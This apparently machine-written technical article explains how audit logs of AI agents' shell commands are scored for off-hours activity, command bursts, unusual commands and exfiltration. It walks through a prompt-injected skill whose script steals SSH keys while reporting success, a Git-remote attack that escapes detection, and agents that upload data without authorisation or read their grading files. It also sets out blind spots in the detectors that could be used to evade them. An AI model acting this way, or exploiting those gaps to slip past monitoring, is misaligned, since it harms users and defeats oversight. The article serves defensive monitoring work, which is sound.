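# Anomaly signals in the audit records of AI agents' shell commands

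## What an audit record of an agent's command contains

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. One common tool is the shell, a text interface that people and programs use to start other programs. An agent with a shell can read files, install software, change code and contact other machines, usually with the privileges of the person who started it. Each command can leave an audit record, which is a stored entry for one action with fields for who acted, what ran, when, where and the result.

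Security teams search these records for misuse and error, and four properties of a command or group of commands can serve as anomaly signals. Off-hours execution is a command run outside declared hours or at an hour with no past activity. An unusual command is one that the agent or similar agents have rarely or never run. An exfiltration signature is a command or sequence of commands that resembles moving sensitive data out of the system. A command burst is a number of commands in a short window that exceeds a fixed limit or past levels. Detecting any of these depends on what the record contains, which depends on where along its path the command is logged.

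### From the tool call to the kernel

A command begins as a tool call, which is structured text in which the model only names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness, the software that runs the model, reads the call, checks whether the rules or the user permit it and, if so, passes the command to the shell. The shell fills in variables and wildcards, splits the line if it joins several programs, and asks the operating system to start them. Those programs may start others (child processes), open files and connect to the network. They do each of these things through a system call, a request to the kernel at the core of the operating system. When the command finishes, the harness receives any output and an exit code, which is zero for success and another number for failure.

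The harness is the best place to log context. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation on telemetry from the coding agent Claude Code, lists a session identifier, the user's email address and an identifier that links each tool call to the prompt that triggered it. When a tool finishes, the harness can log the tool's name, how long it ran, whether it succeeded and the category of any error. A call that the user or a rule rejects appears only in a separate log of permission decisions.

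By default, Claude Code exports nothing to an organisation's own collector. Once someone turns telemetry on, it still leaves out the text of shell commands unless a further option is also set. Without that option, a security team could look for bursts of activity or activity at odd hours, but not for unusual commands. The fields for a finished call also do not include the working directory, network destination or numeric exit code.

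A single harness entry can cover many actions that it doesn't record. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) show this in *AgentSpy* with a tool that records the system calls of an agent and of every process it starts. They took a skill for checking citations (a skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a type of task) and added an instruction to run a script named `sync_cache.sh` before reporting. The script uploaded the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and then ran the validation the task required. The harness log contained one line with the tool, the script's name and exit code 0. The kernel's records showed the script starting, the transfer program `curl` opening the key file, and a connection to an outside host. The exit code was uninformative too, because the script finished by handing over to the validator, which returned the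 code.

The two layers can differ this much without anything malicious happening. In an ordinary run of the same citation task, a snippet of inline code logged as one action by the harness made 35 connections to Crossref, a database of scholarly references. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that treats its agent's commands as opaque for this reason and compares the working folder before and after each one. This comparison detects files that changed, but not files that a program only read or sent elsewhere.

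Operating-system logs have the opposite weakness, because a process number does not identify the agent or task behind the process, and two agents may well use the same program at the same moment. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) calls the separation between the two kinds of log the semantic-runtime observability gap. Operating-system logs also miss some activity. A collector that takes periodic snapshots of running processes will miss a program that starts and ends between two snapshots. A record of an opened file does not show how many bytes were read. A log of new programs omits commands built into the shell, such as `cd`, because they do not start one.

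The slowdown from collecting audit records is harder to determine. Wong and Chen's snapshot collector increased the running times of three test workloads by medians of 62% to 409%. Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from kernel-level logging, but with only ten runs per condition and widely varying running times, they could have detected only a large one. The two results should not be compared, because Wong and Chen timed fixed batches of file operations and Bühler and colleagues timed whole agent runs.

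Wong and Chen consider it unsafe to join the two logs by time when several agents work at once, because a wrong match attributes one agent's action to another. Their method looks for a matching process within at most three seconds of the logged command, links the two only if it finds exactly one candidate, and labels the link as an inference. The link can still be wrong if the collector missed the true process and a similar one is the only candidate left.

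Passing an identifier down the chain is more reliable. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Code can be set to give every shell command a trace identifier, and programs that produce their own trace data then appear under the right tool call. A script written to steal keys is unlikely to produce trace data. Network destinations can also be logged at a point between the harness and the outside world. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs from the coding agent Codex that include each decision by a network proxy to allow or deny a connection.

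### An example record

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, treats an audit record, unlike an ordinary log entry, as evidence with requirements for retention, access and integrity. A similarly named proposal, *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), specifies minimum contents for the record, including identifiers for the agent and task, a timestamp and sequence number, the action's parameters, the reason for the policy decision, a summary of the output and links to operating-system traces.

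In the smaller record below, the command, exit code and destination follow the key-stealing script of Bühler and colleagues, and the other values are made up. The last column refers to a baseline, a statistical summary of the past activity of an agent, user or group, used as the standard for normal activity.

| Field | Example value | Logging point | Signals that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2026-09-14 02:14:07 UTC | Harness or kernel | Off-hours execution, command bursts |
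| Agent | refs-agent-3 | Harness | Any signal that uses the agent's baseline |
| User on whose behalf it acts | m.okafor | Harness | Off-hours execution |
| Session | 7f3a | Harness | Command bursts, exfiltration signatures that span several commands |
| Command | `scripts/sync_cache.sh` | Harness (if command logging is on) or kernel | Unusual commands, exfiltration signatures |
| Directory | `/work/citation-management` | Kernel, or a harness that adds it | Unusual commands |
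| Exit code | 0 | Harness or kernel | None strictly; repeated failures help to explain a burst |
| Destination | drop.example.net:443 | Kernel or network proxy | Exfiltration signatures |

Several of these fields are of little use alone. The off-hours signal needs the user's time zone or a declared schedule as well as the timestamp, because 02:14 UTC is the middle of the night in London and late morning in Tokyo. The command is a relative path, so identifying the file that ran requires the directory. Without the destination, the only evidence for the exfiltration signal is the name `sync_cache.sh`, which looks like housekeeping. Kernel logs give destinations as numeric addresses, and Bühler and colleagues used a separate network recorder to turn them into host names.

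The burst signal depends on what counts as an event. The inline code with 35 connections is one command in a harness log but dozens of events in a kernel log, so a limit of, say, 30 events a minute would be much stricter in the kernel log.

Protecting privacy can also make detection harder. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, sketches an audit entry that stores a hash of a command's parameters, a short digest that can't be reversed to recover them. An auditor can still check whether a given command matches the hash. But similar commands have unrelated hashes, so a system has to score commands for anomalies or signs of exfiltration before hashing them.

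### Denning's model

In a 1980 technical report, James P. Anderson proposed searching audit records for misuse, according to the timeline in *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter on intrusion detection. The general design came from Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which she presented in 1986 and published as a journal article in 1987. Her working hypothesis was that people who exploit a system use it abnormally, so abnormal use can reveal them. Her examples included an intruder with a stolen account who runs different commands than its owner does, an insider who logs in at odd hours and sends documents to a remote printer, and a break-in attempt that produces a high rate of failed passwords.

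The model has six parts. Subjects are whoever acts, normally users or the processes working for them. Objects are what they act on, such as files, programs and devices. An audit record has six fields: subject, action, object, any exception the system raised, resources used, and time. A profile, now called a baseline, describes a subject's normal behaviour towards an object using a measure such as a count of events, the time between two events or the amount of a resource consumed. It also includes a statistical test for abnormal values. Departures from this behaviour are stored in anomaly records. Activity rules set what the system does when a new record arrives or a period ends: update the profile, test for an anomaly, write an anomaly record, and inform the security officer.

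Denning also split compound commands into separate audit records. When a user tried to copy a program into a library directory without permission, her scheme produced one record for executing the copy program, one for reading the source file, and one for the failed write. These records are closer to a kernel log than to a harness log. Her subject field fits agents less well, because the subject was in effect a person. An agent's command has both an agent that issued it and a user on whose behalf it ran, and the two may have quite different habits.

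"An Intrusion-Detection Model" (Denning, 1987) keeps anomaly records separate from audit records because they contain different things. An audit record describes one action on the monitored system. An anomaly record holds the detector's judgement in three fields: the event that led to it, the time, and the profile that the activity departed from. The event may be a single audit record or the end of a period in which a total was too high although every entry was ordinary. In a burst of commands, for example, there is no single command to mark as anomalous. The same audit record can also depart from one profile and fit another (a command may be new to this agent but routine for its team), so the label "anomalous" means little unless the profile is named. Profiles also change, so a judgement made in March may not hold under June's profile, although the record of what ran in March stays the same.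 A harness can instead write the score directly into the audit record, which is simpler but puts a revisable judgement in an entry that a hash chain, if there is one, is meant to keep fixed.

### Counting the errors

A flag is a mark stored with a record when a signal crosses its threshold. It doesn't notify anyone by itself. An alert notifies a person or system that is expected to respond. A team can tolerate many more wrong flags than wrong alerts if it reads the flags only during an investigation.

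A false positive is a legitimate event that the signal flags, and a false negative is a harmful event that it does not flag. The security test by Bühler and colleagues gives counts for both. They ran each of five tasks five times with a malicious instruction in the skill and five times without it, for a total of 50 runs, and applied fixed rules to the system calls. The agent did not carry out the instruction in 7 of the 25 runs that included it, which leaves 18 harmful runs.

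| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Legitimate runs | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 14 | 36 | 50 |

The false-negative rate is the share of harmful events that the signal misses, here 4 of 18, or 22%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate events that it flags, here 0 of 32. Precision is the share of flagged events that are harmful, here 14 of 14. The base rate is the share of all events that are harmful, here 18 of 50, or 36%.

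These results are good, but the two perfect figures need careful interpretation. Zero errors in 32 runs is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 9%. The figures also count whole runs, and a system that scores commands one at a time could raise a false flag on any of the many commands in a run. Half the runs in the experiment carried an attack, whereas harmful commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work. Precision falls with the base rate even if the detector is just as good.

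### Anomalous commands and harmful ones

All four misses in that test came from one attack, in which the script added a malicious remote to the configuration of the version-control program Git. A remote is an address to which Git can send code, and developers add them routinely, so the command was not anomalous. No rule matched because the change stayed inside the permitted folder and did not use the network, but the next push to that address could have leaked the code.

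Harmless activity can also look anomalous. Bühler and colleagues gave the citation task to the same agent and model three times. Two runs never used `curl`. The third used it 32 times and contacted Bing and DuckDuckGo, because the first lookups had failed. A baseline built on the first two runs would flag the third for a new program, new destinations and possibly a burst, although it was only a clumsy attempt at the assigned work and passed every test. OpenAI handles this ambiguity by reading a security alert from the machine together with the Codex logs of the original request, approvals and tool results, so its staff can separate expected behaviour and benign mistakes from activity that needs escalation.

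Real harm has three different causes. Someone other than the user may hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, as with the doctored skill. An agent may also exceed its task with no attacker involved. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent that already had the correct data on its own machine uploaded it to a public paste site, without authorisation, just to get a web address it could cite. In their own tests, they examined 88 task-model pairings in which all three runs had passed and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 (18%). Most often this was network access that nobody had requested, and in six cases the agent read the files used to grade it. Most such activity is harmless, but it shows how often an agent strays from its task while its results look fine.

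The remaining cause is a user who misuses the agent, for example by telling it to collect customer records and send them to a private account. The agent does exactly what the user asked, with access the user legitimately has.

An upload to an outside host can leave the same command, directory, exit code and destination in all three cases. The cases differ in the user's prompt and in what the agent read before it acted. Claude Code leaves the text of prompts out of its telemetry by default, according to Anthropic, while the Codex configuration that OpenAI published turns prompt logging on.

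## How off-hours and burst signals are computed

Off-hours and burst signals require only the time of each call and an identifier for the agent or user, not the text of the command. Several vendors publish their rules for both signals in product documentation, including thresholds and severity levels. The documentation gives no false-positive or false-negative rates, so it doesn't show how accurate the detectors are.

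Together, three products use most of the common designs. KavachOS is a permission system for agents that can also search its audit log for anomalies. SecureAuth's *Anomalies* documents a monitoring product that compares users and agents with their past activity. NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection* describes a similar feature in software that runs agents.

All three count tool calls in general, so a file read counts as much as a shell command. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls from coding agents on GitHub, and only 37.4% of them involved the shell. A limit meant for all calls is therefore much looser if a team applies it to shell commands alone. SecureAuth's volume detector covers calls over the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, so it may not cover a shell built into the harness.

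### Declared and learned hours

The simpler off-hours rule compares the time of a call with a preset window. In KavachOS, a permission can have a start and end time in UTC, and a template for business hours runs from 09:00 to 17:00. A search of the audit log reports calls outside the window as off-hours activity at "info", the lowest of three severity levels. An agent without a window can't produce this finding. KavachOS also denies calls outside the window, so most findings are presumably refused attempts rather than commands that ran. Waxell, another product that restricts agents, uses its window only to block or warn, and its check after a run does nothing, according to its *Time-of-Day Gating Policy* documentation.

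SecureAuth instead infers off-hours from each user's past activity. Its rule fires when a user makes at least 15 calls in an hour of the day (UTC) in which they have had no activity for the past 60 days, provided they have also had none in the hours just before and after it. For someone who has only worked from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, the rule can fire between 18:00 and 08:00.

The user also needs at least 14 hours of prior history, but SecureAuth doesn't define how those hours are counted. If any hour with activity counts, two working days are enough, and a user's first late evening could trigger the rule in the first week. If they must be 14 different hours of the day, the rule never applies to someone who always works the same eight hours.

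Some misses follow from this design. The rule can never trigger for a new user or for one who is active around the clock. Eight active hours spaced evenly through the day are also enough to disable it, because each active hour also covers its two neighbours. A single session at 02:00 stops the rule from triggering between 01:00 and 04:00 for the next 60 days. Even a small session may have this effect, as SecureAuth doesn't state whether the 15-call minimum also applies to the history.

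The minimum can make the rule miss attacks that need few commands. The script that stole SSH keys in the test by Bühler and colleagues ran from a single logged call, so it would trigger the rule only if the agent made at least 14 other calls in the same hour. SecureAuth describes the off-hours rule only for users, although it scores call volume separately for users and agent instances. If an agent's calls count towards its user's history, an overnight job could make night-time activity look normal for the user too.

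Elastic's *Time functions*, part of the documentation for a widely used log-analysis system, describes a more specific learned rule. The rule models the times of day when each process normally runs, so a nightly backup at 02:00 does not make a file transfer at 02:00 look normal. A related function models the whole week, so it can distinguish a Sunday afternoon from a Tuesday afternoon. SecureAuth's rule would treat the two alike because it considers only the hour of the day.

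### Is 3 a.m. unusual for an agent?

Off-hours rules come from monitoring people. *AdaptAuth* (2025), a proposal for password security, gives the usual rationale that most people log in at consistent times, while attackers often work at odd hours or in another time zone. A login at 3 a.m. may therefore indicate a stolen account, especially if it comes from a new device.

TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion article by a field chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, argues that activity at 3 a.m. is not inherently suspicious for agents, because they may legitimately operate continuously. The relevant comparison is then with that agent's own past activity. Exabeam has a commercial interest in behavioural monitoring, but some other products are consistent with the argument. Microsoft lists six risk detections for agents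 in its identity-protection service. One is a spike in sign-ins compared with the agent's usual frequency, and none concerns the time of day.

How often agents work at night depends on what starts them. In the GitHub data, about 87% of sessions began with a comment, review, prompt or issue assignment, which usually come from people. Richards and colleagues grouped scheduled runs with other rare triggers, which together made up 0.1% of sessions. The data cover public repositories on one platform, and agents that maintain servers or answer customers probably have a very different pattern.

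Studies of developers also find only modest differences in off-hours work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of one company, found that the off-hours share of developers' activity rose from 7% to 11% after they adopted AI. It estimated a within-developer effect of about 2 percentage points, and defined off-hours as more than five hours from a developer's own usual time in 2024. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits containing AI-involved code fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits. Both studies use the timestamps of finished work, which can differ from when an agent ran its commands. Still, coding agents seem to mostly keep the hours of the people who use them, so an unfamiliar hour has some value as a signal for these agents.

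The hour may still matter for an agent that runs all night, because there may be nobody supervising it. Darktrace, a security company, describes ransomware attackers who gain access early and then wait for a night, weekend or holiday to encrypt files, because monitoring is weaker and responses are slower. In another Darktrace case, an early-morning attack succeeded when the company's software needed human approval to block the infection and probably nobody was around to give it. Darktrace sells automated responses, so it has an interest in publishing such cases, but the reasoning is sound. A harmful command at 03:00 can do more damage before someone stops it, whatever the agent's usual hours.

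The objection concerns the probability that a command at 3 a.m. is harmful, while the reply concerns how much damage a harmful one would do. A learned baseline can help estimate the probability but not the damage, because it treats an agent's regular night work as normal even if nobody watches it. To mark unsupervised commands, a team needs a declared window that matches the hours when its staff are on duty.

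Vendors treat an unusual hour as weak evidence even for human users. Elastic's published detection rule *Unusual Hour for a User to Logon* has a severity of "low" and a risk score of 21. In its notes on false positives, Elastic points out that users may need to work outside business hours.

### Time zones and scheduled jobs

A declared window is accurate only if its time zone is right. In winter, KavachOS's template of 09:00 to 17:00 UTC matches an ordinary working day in London, but it runs from 03:00 to 11:00 in Chicago and from 18:00 to 02:00 in Tokyo. The documented window also has no field for the day of the week. Waxell's windows have a named time zone and a list of weekdays, and they can run past midnight.

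Learned rules don't need a declared time zone as long as the user stays in one. *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling* (2022) avoided the time zone problem by considering only employees in a single country. Even then, some users logged in mostly during working hours and others had no such clear pattern.

A shared agent is harder to model. If it serves offices in London, Chicago and Tokyo from 09:00 to 17:00 local time, its activity covers almost the whole day in UTC, and a rule like SecureAuth's could never fire for it.

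Daylight saving time causes a smaller problem. Elastic warns that regular events can look anomalous when the clocks change, because the baseline is in UTC and the events move by an hour. The model then adjusts to the new times quickly. SecureAuth's allowance for neighbouring hours would cover the one-hour shift.

Scheduled jobs are the most common legitimate reason for machine activity at night. *A Graph Based Framework for Malicious Insider Threat Detection* (2018) gives backups and log rotation as expected causes of late logins by system accounts. With a declared window, a team has to exempt these jobs, and Waxell provides a list of exempt workflow types. With a learned rule, a new nightly job causes a flag or two and then becomes part of the baseline. Other commands at the same hour then look normal too, unless the system models each process separately. Learned rules can also flag daytime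 activity. In Elastic's example, an event at 3 p.m. is unusual because events normally occur between 3 a.m. and 5 a.m.

### Three ways to score a burst

Ordinary agent work comes in bursts. *CacheWise* (2026), a study of traces from Claude Code users, describes how one user request triggers a chain of model requests and tool calls with irregular gaps between them. A burst rule has to distinguish this pattern from a runaway loop or an attack, and the three products do so in different ways.

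| Product | Off-hours rule | Burst rule | Severity of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| KavachOS | Outside a declared UTC window | More than 100 calls an hour, adjustable | Warning |
| NabaOS | None documented | More than 3 times the average hourly count | Medium from 3 times, high from 6, critical above 9 |
| SecureAuth | At least 15 calls in an hour that is new to the user | At least 30 calls, and far above the median for the same hour of day | Low when it fires, medium from a score of 8, high from 20, critical from 40 |

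A fixed limit such as KavachOS's needs no history, so it works from an agent's first hour, and an attacker can't raise it by gradually increasing the agent's activity. But it doesn't account for what the agent normally does.

Normal use can reach the default limit of 100 calls an hour. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls by 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. The average request led to 10.8 calls and took 4.3 minutes. An agent that kept up this pace without a break would make its hundredth call after about 40 minutes. One request in a hundred led to at least 113 calls. But the median session had only 25 calls, so the limit would mostly flag the heaviest users.

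NabaOS divides the count for the current hour by the agent's rolling hourly average. In its example, an agent that averages 5 calls an hour makes 18 in the current hour, which gives a ratio of 3.6 and a medium alert. NabaOS sends a notification for a medium anomaly, may pause the agent for a high one, and halts it for a critical one. NabaOS acknowledges that it misses attacks in the first 24 hours, when it only builds a profile and sends no alerts.

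The ratio depends heavily on how the average treats idle hours, which NabaOS doesn't explain. Suppose idle hours count and an agent spreads its calls evenly over 8 hours of each day. Its 24-hour average is then a third of its working rate, so every normal working hour has a ratio of 3, which is the threshold. An agent that does all its work in one hour each night has a ratio of 24 in that hour, whether it makes 50 calls or 5,000, so NabaOS would rate a routine backup as critical and halt it. If idle hours don't count, both agents have a normal ratio of 1.

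SecureAuth avoids this by comparing each hour with the same hour over the previous 60 days. If a job makes 300 calls at 02:00 every night, that count is normal at 02:00 but may not be at 15:00. The comparison uses a robust deviation, which is the new count's distance above the median divided by the typical spread. The rule triggers at 3.5 for users and 5 for agents, because agents "run hotter". The count must also reach 30 calls and exceed the subject's 90th percentile. Unusually low counts never trigger the rule.

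### The robust score

The standard method comes from Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a short guide for quality-control engineers. The first step is to find the median of the past values. Next comes the median absolute deviation (MAD): take the distance of each past value from the median, ignoring its sign, and find the median of those distances. The score of a new value is then

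score = 0.6745 × (value − median) / MAD

The constant 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations. In large samples from a normal distribution, the MAD is about 0.6745 standard deviations, so a score of 2 means roughly two standard deviations above the median.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin used the median and MAD because a few extreme values barely affect them, unlike the mean and standard deviation. An outlier increases the standard deviation used to calculate its own z-score, which limits how high that score can go. In a sample of ten that includes the outlier, an ordinary z-score can't exceed 2.85, so no value could ever reach the popular cut-off of 3. For the version based on the median and MAD, they suggested a cut-off of 3.5, which SecureAuth also uses for users.

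Suppose an agent made 40, 42, 45, 48, 50, 52 and 60 calls during the same hour on seven earlier days. The median is 48. The distances from it are 8, 6, 3, 0, 2, 4 and 12, and their median is 4. Today the agent makes 90 calls in that hour, 42 above the median. Its score is 0.6745 × 42 / 4 = 7.1, so the robust rule fires with low severity. If the agent's overall hourly average is also the mean of these seven counts, 48.1, the ratio is 90 / 48.1 = 1.9. Neither the ratio rule nor the fixed limit fires.

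| Rule | Result for 90 calls | Lowest count that fires |
|---|---|---|
| Robust score, user threshold of 3.5 | 7.1, flag | 69 |
| Robust score, agent threshold of 5 | 7.1, flag | 78 |
| Fixed limit of 100 an hour | No flag | 101 |
| Ratio above 3 | 1.9, no flag | 145 |

The severity bands also differ. At 286 calls, this agent would reach SecureAuth's critical band, but NabaOS would rate the burst as medium because the ratio would still be just under 6.

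The robust rule is the most sensitive in this example because the agent's past counts varied so little. Another agent with counts of 5, 10, 20, 48, 90, 150 and 200 has the same median, but its MAD is 42, so 90 calls score only 0.67 and the rule would not fire below 360. An attacker could hide hundreds of extra calls in such an agent's work. In contrast, a nightly job with a median of 50 and a MAD of 1 would trigger the rule at 58 calls, perhaps because someone added a few files to a folder. If more than half of the past counts are identical, the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. SecureAuth doesn't explain how it handles that case.

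An earlier burst distorts the median and MAD less than it distorts the average. If the count of 60 had been 400, the median and MAD would stay the same, and so would the score of 7.1. The average would double to 97, and the ratio rule would need more than 290 calls to fire. SecureAuth's extra conditions make its signal partly sensitive to past bursts. A count has to exceed the subject's 90th percentile, which frequent past bursts can raise, and a count below the subject's historical maximum lowers the severity by one band. The severity can rise by one band if the subject has the most extreme value among at least 20 peers in the organisation.

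These calculations assume that SecureAuth uses the conventional constant, which its documentation does not state. Some software leaves the constant out of the score. For example, hyperfine, a tool for timing command-line programs, puts the scaling factor in its threshold instead. Without the constant, 90 calls would score 42 / 4 = 10.5, which is medium instead of low in SecureAuth's bands. A customer could check whether SecureAuth uses the constant, because it displays the robust score, the median and the MAD for each anomaly of this kind.

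A cut-off of 3.5 or 5 also doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate. Even in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's simulations with normally distributed data, the cut-off for a given error rate changed with the sample size. For a false-label rate of 2.5%, it was 5.08 with ten values and 3.92 with forty. Tool-call counts are far from normally distributed. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the mean session had 101 calls, four times the median, and 1% of sessions had 1,438 or more. A threshold that looks strict for normal data could fire often on data like these.

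### What changes the count

All three rules start from a count of calls, which depends on several choices, including the length of the window. Sixty calls within one minute followed by an hour of silence would stay within KavachOS's hourly limit, but a shorter window could detect them. Scarab Project's *CLI Reference*, the documentation for another agent system, describes a limit on tool calls per minute, and NabaOS raises a medium anomaly for more than 10 messages in a minute.

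A short window has the opposite weakness. The agent in the example could make 75 calls an hour for six hours without reaching the threshold of 78, although 450 calls would be well above its usual total. Packt's *Multi-bucket anomalies*, a book chapter on Elastic's software, covers cases where no single interval is very unusual but a longer stretch is. The position of the window matters as well. If 90 calls run from 14:30 to 15:30 and the system counts by clock hour, it may record 45 calls in each of two hours, both below the threshold.

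Retries inflate the count without adding new behaviour, as with the 32 uses of `curl` in one of the citation runs by Bühler and colleagues. Some products therefore have separate rules for failures. Scarab Project reports when the same tool fails repeatedly in a row. SecureAuth has one rule for an unusual error rate and another that counts how many different tools the policy blocked within an hour. An agent that retries a single blocked tool never triggers the second rule, but it can trigger a third, which fires at 10 blocked calls of any kind in an hour and is rated high at 25.

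Calls to Codex's `write_stdin` tool also add to a burst count, even though they start no new command. Codex uses the tool to wait for an earlier command to finish or to interrupt it. These calls made up about 24% of the Codex calls for which Zhu and colleagues had full timing data.

When an agent starts parallel sub-agents to work on parts of a task, the burst signal can depend on whether the log assigns their calls to the parent or to each sub-agent. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of almost 2 million tool calls from real coding sessions, 5.7% of calls created or managed tasks and sub-agents. If an agent starts five sub-agents that make 25 calls each within an hour, and the log assigns all 125 calls to the parent, the total exceeds KavachOS's fixed limit. If each sub-agent has its own identifier, each count stays below both that limit and SecureAuth's minimum of 30.

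Sub-agents with their own identifiers also lack a history. If NabaOS treated each one as a new agent, a sub-agent that ran for ten minutes would end within the 24-hour learning period and could never cause an alert. SecureAuth reduces the problem by scoring the user's total as well as each agent instance. When an agent's anomaly exactly duplicates the user's, SecureAuth removes the agent's.

The largest differences come from counting calls instead of the processes they start. A script counts as one call, so an attacker, or an agent that often uses scripts, can do a lot of work without triggering a burst signal. Counting child processes would reveal much of this work but also make routine software builds look like bursts, because one build command can start hundreds of compiler processes.

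## How unusual commands and exfiltration are recognised

To find unusual commands and signs of exfiltration, a detector needs the content of each command as well as its time. It compares each command with earlier ones or with a list of suspicious patterns. Commands rarely repeat exactly, so the detector first has to normalise them, or convert them to a standard form.

### Preparing the command text

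Suppose an agent processes a batch of data every night and uploads the result:

`cat /work/run-8841/results.csv | gzip | curl -T - https://files.example.org/run-8841`

The vertical bars are pipes, which pass the output of one program to the next. Here `cat` reads the file, `gzip` compresses it and `curl` uploads it. A detector splits the line at the pipes and then separates each program's name from its arguments, which are the options and values after it. It has to keep quoted text whole, because a vertical bar inside quotation marks is ordinary text.

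The next step is to replace values that change for unimportant reasons. *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025) gives memory addresses as an example. A new address in a log line is not an anomaly, so the method replaces these addresses, IP addresses and other numbers with fixed tokens. Replacing too little or too much causes opposite errors:

| What the detector replaces | File as stored | Upload address as stored | Result |
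|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `/work/run-8841/results.csv` | `https://files.example.org/run-8841` | Every night's upload looks new |
| Numbers | `/work/run-<n>/results.csv` | `https://files.example.org/run-<n>` | Nightly uploads match, and a new folder or host still looks new |
| All paths and addresses | `<file>` | `<url>` | Uploading a private key to an unknown host looks like the nightly job |

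Some published methods are close to the last row. *Shell Language Processing* (2021) replaces every domain with `example.com` and every IP address with `1.1.1.1`. It recommends a similar substitution in production, because a model may otherwise memorise the addresses in its training data. This suits a model that classifies commands by their structure, but such a model can't detect a new destination.

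*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) deals with attacks that use a system's own programs. Its method keeps a little more detail, replacing a file name with a general token and a second token for the extension. The extension can matter because attackers have used some extensions as a disguise. For this reason, one rule from the monitoring company Datadog treats a production system's download of a `.jpg` file as suspicious. The method also converts all text to lower case, which would lose information from `curl` commands, where `-T` uploads a file and `-t` sets an unrelated option.

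*Unsupervised Log Anomaly Detection with Few Unique Tokens* (2023) also replaces numbers, but uses different tokens for zero and non-zero values, so exit codes still distinguish success from failure. *Anomaly Detection of Command Shell Sessions based on DistilBERT* (2023) removes commands repeated in loops and command lines with error messages. The remaining text is easier to model, but a system that also looks for repeated failures or bursts would have to count them before removing these lines.

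The logged text can also differ from what runs, because the shell first fills in variables and decodes some characters. *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, imitates several of these steps by rewriting the text without executing any of it. It does not use a full parser for the shell language, because a parser would be complex and developers might be tempted to let it evaluate commands embedded in other commands, which could run the code being checked. A kernel log avoids this mismatch for separate programs, because it records their arguments after the shell has filled them in.

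A detector can use several forms of a command at once, measuring rarity on the normalised command, checking the domain for first use, and applying fixed rules to the original text. Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists both the file path the agent reported and the resolved path, which shows the actual file after the system follows any links. Without the resolved path, a detector would count two names for one file as two files.

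### First use of a tool, path or domain

The simplest way to recognise an unusual action is to check whether it has happened before. NabaOS keeps a list of known tools, network domains and file paths for each agent, and raises a "scope anomaly" when the agent uses one that isn't listed. A new tool has low severity and a new domain has medium severity. A new path usually has low severity, but it has high severity if it leads to credentials, such as an SSH key or the passwords that programs often keep in a `.env` file.

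NabaOS raises no alerts during its 24-hour learning period, but it still adds to the lists. If an attacker controls the agent on its first day, the attacker's domain becomes known. After that day, a single use makes a resource known. The documentation describes this as a way to handle false positives, since a legitimate new tool causes only one anomaly. But a second transfer to a malicious domain wouldn't cause a scope anomaly either, and one legitimate read of an SSH key would stop the high-severity warning for later reads. The documentation doesn't specify whether a blocked request also counts as a use.

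NabaOS compares hashes of full paths, so if a folder's name includes a new run number, it treats every file in that folder as new. Each list holds at most 10,000 entries, so an agent that creates 500 files a day would fill the path list in 20 days. NabaOS then adds no more paths until older entries expire. Until then, it would presumably raise an anomaly each time the agent used an unlisted path, however often the agent had used it before.

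SecureAuth has similar rules for tools, Model Context Protocol servers and language models, but it only checks whether the user has used them in the last 90 days or more. If a user connects to a new server and tries ten of its tools, SecureAuth combines these events into one anomaly. It creates a separate anomaly for a tool that is new to the whole organisation. This distinction is useful because a tool that colleagues already use is more likely to be a legitimate choice than one nobody has used.

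If a detector discards old activity, a tool that someone uses only for quarterly reports could look new every time, because the reports are 90 to 92 days apart. SecureAuth's detectors run about every 15 minutes, so an agent could finish a transfer well before the anomaly appears.

Neither product's new-tool rule helps much with programs run inside a shell. If the agent runs all its commands through one shell tool, that tool is no longer new after the first command, and a program the agent has never used before doesn't count as a new tool. A team would need to extract the program's name from each command and keep a separate list of programs.

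Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025) flags the first time an AI tool on macOS contacts a domain. Because new domains are common in ordinary work, the rule exempts about 70 domain patterns, including those for code hosts, package registries, cloud services and AI companies.

Whether first use means much depends on how varied the agent's work is. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, compare coding agents to interactive users and argue that baselines are hard to establish for them because the prompt, not the program's code, determines what the agent does. Ben Naim (2026), in *How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud*, gives the example of a support agent that has read one database table, written to another and sent about forty short emails a day for three weeks. For that agent, a query to a new table is a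 clear change. The two positions are compatible because Hernández and Lo Prete describe general-purpose agents, while Ben Naim describes an agent with a single job. All three work for companies that sell monitoring.

### Scoring rarity

A first-use rule treats a command that ran once last month the same as one that runs every minute. A rarity score distinguishes them by using the command's estimated probability, p:

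score = −log₂ p

The score is in bits, and each extra bit means the command is half as likely. A command with a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 scores 10 bits.

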